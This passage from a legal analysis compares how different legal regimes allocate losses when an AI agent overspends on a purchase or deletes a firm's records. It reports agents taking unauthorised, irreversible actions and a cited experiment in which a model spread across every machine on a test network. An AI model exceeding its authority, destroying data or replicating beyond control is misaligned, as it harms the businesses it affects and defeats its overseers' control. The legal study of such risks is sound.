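Under the electronic agent statutes, the company can't rely on a number that existed only in its settings. UNCITRAL explains in its guide to the 2024 model law that attribution doesn't require the user to know about each operation, or a court to find out what the user actually had in mind. The optional article on unexpected outputs wouldn't help the company either, because a new supplier had no reason to think the order was unexpected.

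The two businesses could agree otherwise in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner found no common understanding of what an "unexpected outcome" is, so their draft contract terms offer a choice of definitions. If the parties define it as an action outside the limits written into their contract, a secret limit doesn't count. If they define it by what both could reasonably expect, a court would look at the kind of agent and what the contract lets it do. They can also define it as an action that deviates from the settings the user chose under the contract. Under this last definition, the company could argue that the order was unexpected even though the supplier never saw the limit. The draft also has each party promise that its settings match the contract, which partly protects the supplier, though a careful supplier would want the limit itself in writing too.

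Restricted agency gives the least certain result. Saparwadi and colleagues at one point make an exception for unforeseen behaviour, which would leave the supplier with nothing. They also ask whether the user's consent is still valid once the agent has acted in a way nobody predicted, a problem they call algorithmic *gharar*, after the Islamic prohibition on contracts with excessive uncertainty. If this problem made the order void, the supplier would again recover nothing under the contract, however strict the rule on liability.

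### Incident B: the deleted records

The agent's capacity to act doesn't matter when it deletes a database, because nobody needs to decide whether a deletion is valid, as they might with a contract.

| Approach | Who owes compensation? | Who pays? | Firm recovers | Who bears the shortfall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child under Hanafi law | The agent | The fund | €100,000 | Firm, €300,000 |
| Enslaved wrongdoer under Hanafi law | The agent, unless the company chooses to pay | The company, by giving up the agent | €20,000 | Firm, €380,000 |
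| Restricted agency, strict version | The company (unsettled) | The company | €400,000 | Nobody |
| Electronic agent statutes | No rule | Nobody, under the statutes | €0 | Firm, €400,000 |
| Negligence, as in the airline case | The company, if careless | The company, if careless | €400,000 or €0 | Nobody, or firm, €400,000 |
| Electronic person, or company without members, with only the fund | The new legal person (unsettled) | The fund | €100,000 | Firm, €300,000 |
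| Teubner's operator liability | The company, if the agent's decision was unlawful (unsettled) | The company | €400,000 | Nobody |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody | Nobody | €0 | Firm, €400,000 |
| California's ban on blaming the AI | The company, if careless | The company, if careless | €400,000 or €0 | Nobody, or firm, €400,000 |

The child's row assumes that a court would treat digital records as property that someone can destroy, which is unsettled. The firm gets the €100,000 fund and is still owed the other €300,000, which it will probably never receive. Under the German rules on toddlers, the agent would owe nothing, and the company would pay the full €400,000 unless it had one of the supervisor's defences.

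Under the merchant slave rules, the supplier, which chose to deal with the agent, recovers two thirds of its money. The firm, which made no such choice, recovers only 5 per cent, because the company can settle a claim for harm by giving up the agent. It would give up an agent worth €20,000 rather than pay €400,000, and it could keep the fund.

The firm cannot claim compensation under the EU directive, even if the agent's software was plainly defective, because the firm is not a human being and its records are business data. It would have to sue under national law and would usually have to prove fault.

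### Where the approaches agree and where they part

The supplier does best when the agent has no legal capacity. Under the electronic agent statutes, the supplier can claim the full €180,000 from the company. When the agent itself becomes a debtor, the supplier loses its claim against the company and gets €120,000 or €100,000. The firm likewise recovers its whole loss from a strictly liable company, but only a quarter of it from an electronic person with a fund.

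So a contract can be valid even if the thing that made it has no capacity, provided that somebody with capacity answers for it. Compensation requires a debtor with property. If an agent had legal duties but owned nothing, it would owe the firm €400,000 but could pay none of it, and the firm would get nothing unless the agent's breach also made the company liable. The infant in Hanafi law can pay €100,000 only because the example gives it a fund.

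A fund looks much better for the victims if the company is insolvent. Suppose its creditors receive 20 cents for every euro it owes. The supplier then recovers €180,000 × 0.20 = €36,000 from the company, and the firm recovers €400,000 × 0.20 = €80,000. A fund that the company's other creditors could not claim would pay either victim €100,000. If the company remained liable for the balance, the supplier would recover €100,000 + (€80,000 × 0.20) = €116,000, and the firm €100,000 + (€300,000 × 0.20) = €160,000. The victims therefore do best with a separate fund on top of the company's liability, while a fund that replaces that liability protects them only if the company was going to fail anyway.

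### The six questions

The two capacities help fill in some columns of these tables, but several results depend on other things. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) list six questions that the law must be able to answer for every act of an AI agent. They use the term "legal attribution gap" for the lack of answers at the speed agents work.

| Question | What the two capacities contribute |
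|---|---|
| For which legal person does the agent act? | They limit the candidates to those who can owe, but don't choose between them |
| Does that person have authority for the act, and did it pass to the agent? | Nothing |
| Does that person have the capacity to act? | The whole answer |
| What rights and obligations follow? | They determine who could hold them |
| Can anyone enforce them, and how? | Nothing |
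| Who is liable for any loss, and for how much? | They determine who could be a debtor |

The question of capacity is about the person or company behind the agent. Blycha and colleagues give the example of a minor, who can't enter certain transactions. In both incidents the user is an ordinary company with the capacity to bear duties and the capacity to act, so capacity isn't in dispute.

### Authority

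The company in Incident A had the power to buy €180,000 worth of boxes, but it had authorised its agent to spend only €50,000. Neither fact depends on whether the agent can understand a sale or hold a debt. A human purchasing manager with full capacity could exceed the same limit.

Blycha and colleagues illustrate the problem with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice makes payments for a bank, and Bob manages money for one of its corporate customers. Their digital keys show that each may connect to the other's system, but their spending limits are recorded on paper and in separate systems that neither agent can read during the transaction. The supplier of the boxes was in the same position, because a valid login confirmed that it was dealing with the company's software but included nothing about the €50,000.

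Under ostensible authority, the company is bound by a human agent's order if the company's words or conduct made the agent appear authorised and the supplier reasonably relied on this. A court that treated software as a representative would have to decide whether the company made the €180,000 order appear authorised just by connecting its purchasing agent to the internet.

Blycha and colleagues want to prevent such disputes with a system they call the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. The company would register its agent and attach the spending limit in a form that other software could check. Before each act, a program would allow it, refuse it or pass it on for a decision. If it worked, the order for boxes would have gone to a manager and not to the supplier. But the design still needs testing, and Blycha and colleagues leave open whether a credential that overstated the limit would bind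 the company. A supplier that could have looked up the limit but didn't may also find it harder to show that it relied on the agent reasonably.

### Enforcement

Under the merchant slave rule, the supplier can't collect the remaining €60,000 because the debtor has nothing left. Enforcement also fails if nobody can find the debtor. Blycha and colleagues describe the "orphan" agent, whose deployer has dissolved, died, hidden its identity or never existed as a legal person. They cite a simplified experiment by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to every machine on an eight-machine network in four of five trials, though the researchers had made the machines trivial to break into. If a copy like that had deleted the firm's records, there might be no company to sue, and the firm would then recover none of the €400,000 it was owed under strict liability.

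They would make registration a condition of doing business, so that other participants would turn away an agent with nobody behind it. That could stop such an agent from buying boxes. It would do less about Incident B, because an agent can delete a database without dealing with anyone, and they accept that stopping break-ins remains a matter for network security. A common compensation fund like the one Saparwadi and colleagues propose would help the firm more.

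### Dividing the loss

In the tables, "the company" is the only possible payer besides the agent. In practice, one business may develop the model, another may run the platform, a third may deploy the agent, and an individual user may give it instructions. All of them can owe money, so the capacity to bear duties doesn't help choose among them.

Blycha and colleagues prefer a division of losses agreed in advance, which the parties can price and insure, to one that puts every loss on the deployer. They would also match responsibility to control, so a company that owns the finished system wouldn't automatically answer for parts of it that it can't control. According to their summary, Kolt would look at each participant's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it.

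Suppose a contract allocates half of any loss to the deployer, 30 per cent to the developer and 20 per cent to the platform. For the deleted records, a loss of €400,000, their shares are €200,000, €120,000 and €80,000. If the developer is insolvent and the firm can claim only each participant's share, the firm loses €120,000. If it can claim the whole sum from any of them, the deployer and the platform cover the developer's share. The firm never signed the contract, so there is little reason for it to bear a loss caused by the insolvency of a partner the others chose.

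California is testing in court how far a developer answers for its own agents. On 16 November 2026 it filed a case against OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled people about their safety.

### Fault, causation and proof

Several rows for Incident B end in "€400,000 or €0". Where the company is liable only if it was careless, a court would have to decide what a careful company would have done, such as limiting the agent's access to other people's systems. The €50,000 spending limit shows that this company thought about risk, but the limit did nothing to protect the firm's records.

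The company might argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. Blycha and colleagues answer that only the kind of harm needs to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. Published incidents of agents taking unauthorised, irreversible actions therefore count against a deployer, even if no agent had ever deleted customer records while comparing prices. This answer is convincing, but it doesn't show which precautions would have been enough.

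Agency law can reward an operator for controlling its agent less, a point Blycha and colleagues take from Kolt. The Majalla's rule for a rider on a bolting horse can have the same effect.

The firm must also show that somebody's carelessness caused its loss. A developer may argue that the agent's own decision came between the developer's carelessness and the loss. *Operational Agency* (2026) rejects this argument where the developer built a high-risk system and failed to reduce the risk, because the agent's infringing act is then the danger the developer created. The paper proposes a graph that gives more weight to whoever contributed more. Most of the weight falls on the developer if the user is naive, but it may fall heavily on both developer and user if the user is sophisticated.

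The same paper deals with agents that create sub-agents to do part of their work. Suppose the purchasing agent had handed the price search to a sub-agent, and the developer's design prevented the company from seeing what the sub-agent did. The company's failure to step in would not excuse the developer, because that failure was a foreseeable result of the design. This seems right about the developer, but the company may still have been careless in using a system it couldn't watch.

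The firm first has to find out whose agent it was. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the evidence is usually split between the victim, which sees what happened on its own system, and the vendor, which has logs linking each session to an account. The vendor has no efficient way to use the victim's report to find the right session among the many running at once. In the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the connection to OpenAI emerged only when two separate investigations met. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene.

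Human attackers can be as hard to trace as agents, but agents act faster and across many systems, and sometimes cause harm that no operator intended. *Who Owns This Agent?* calls for a procedure that would let a victim send the vendor a request, based on what the victim observed, that the vendor could quickly match to a session. This would not require every agent to reveal its operator all the time. Unlike registration, the procedure would begin only after something had gone wrong. It would depend on the vendor keeping the logs and cooperating.

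Under Hanafi law, payment also depended on the form of proof. Akyüz and Hacak cite al-Sarakhsi for the rule that a claim for destroyed property attached to an enslaved person's sale value if evidence established the destruction. A debt that rested on the enslaved person's own admission generally had to wait until the person was freed, presumably because an admission would otherwise let the enslaved person dispose of the owner's property. An AI agent's log could raise a similar question. If a court treated the entry "records deleted" as the agent's admission, the firm would recover nothing for now under this rule, but if it treated the log as independent evidence, the firm could claim the €20,000.
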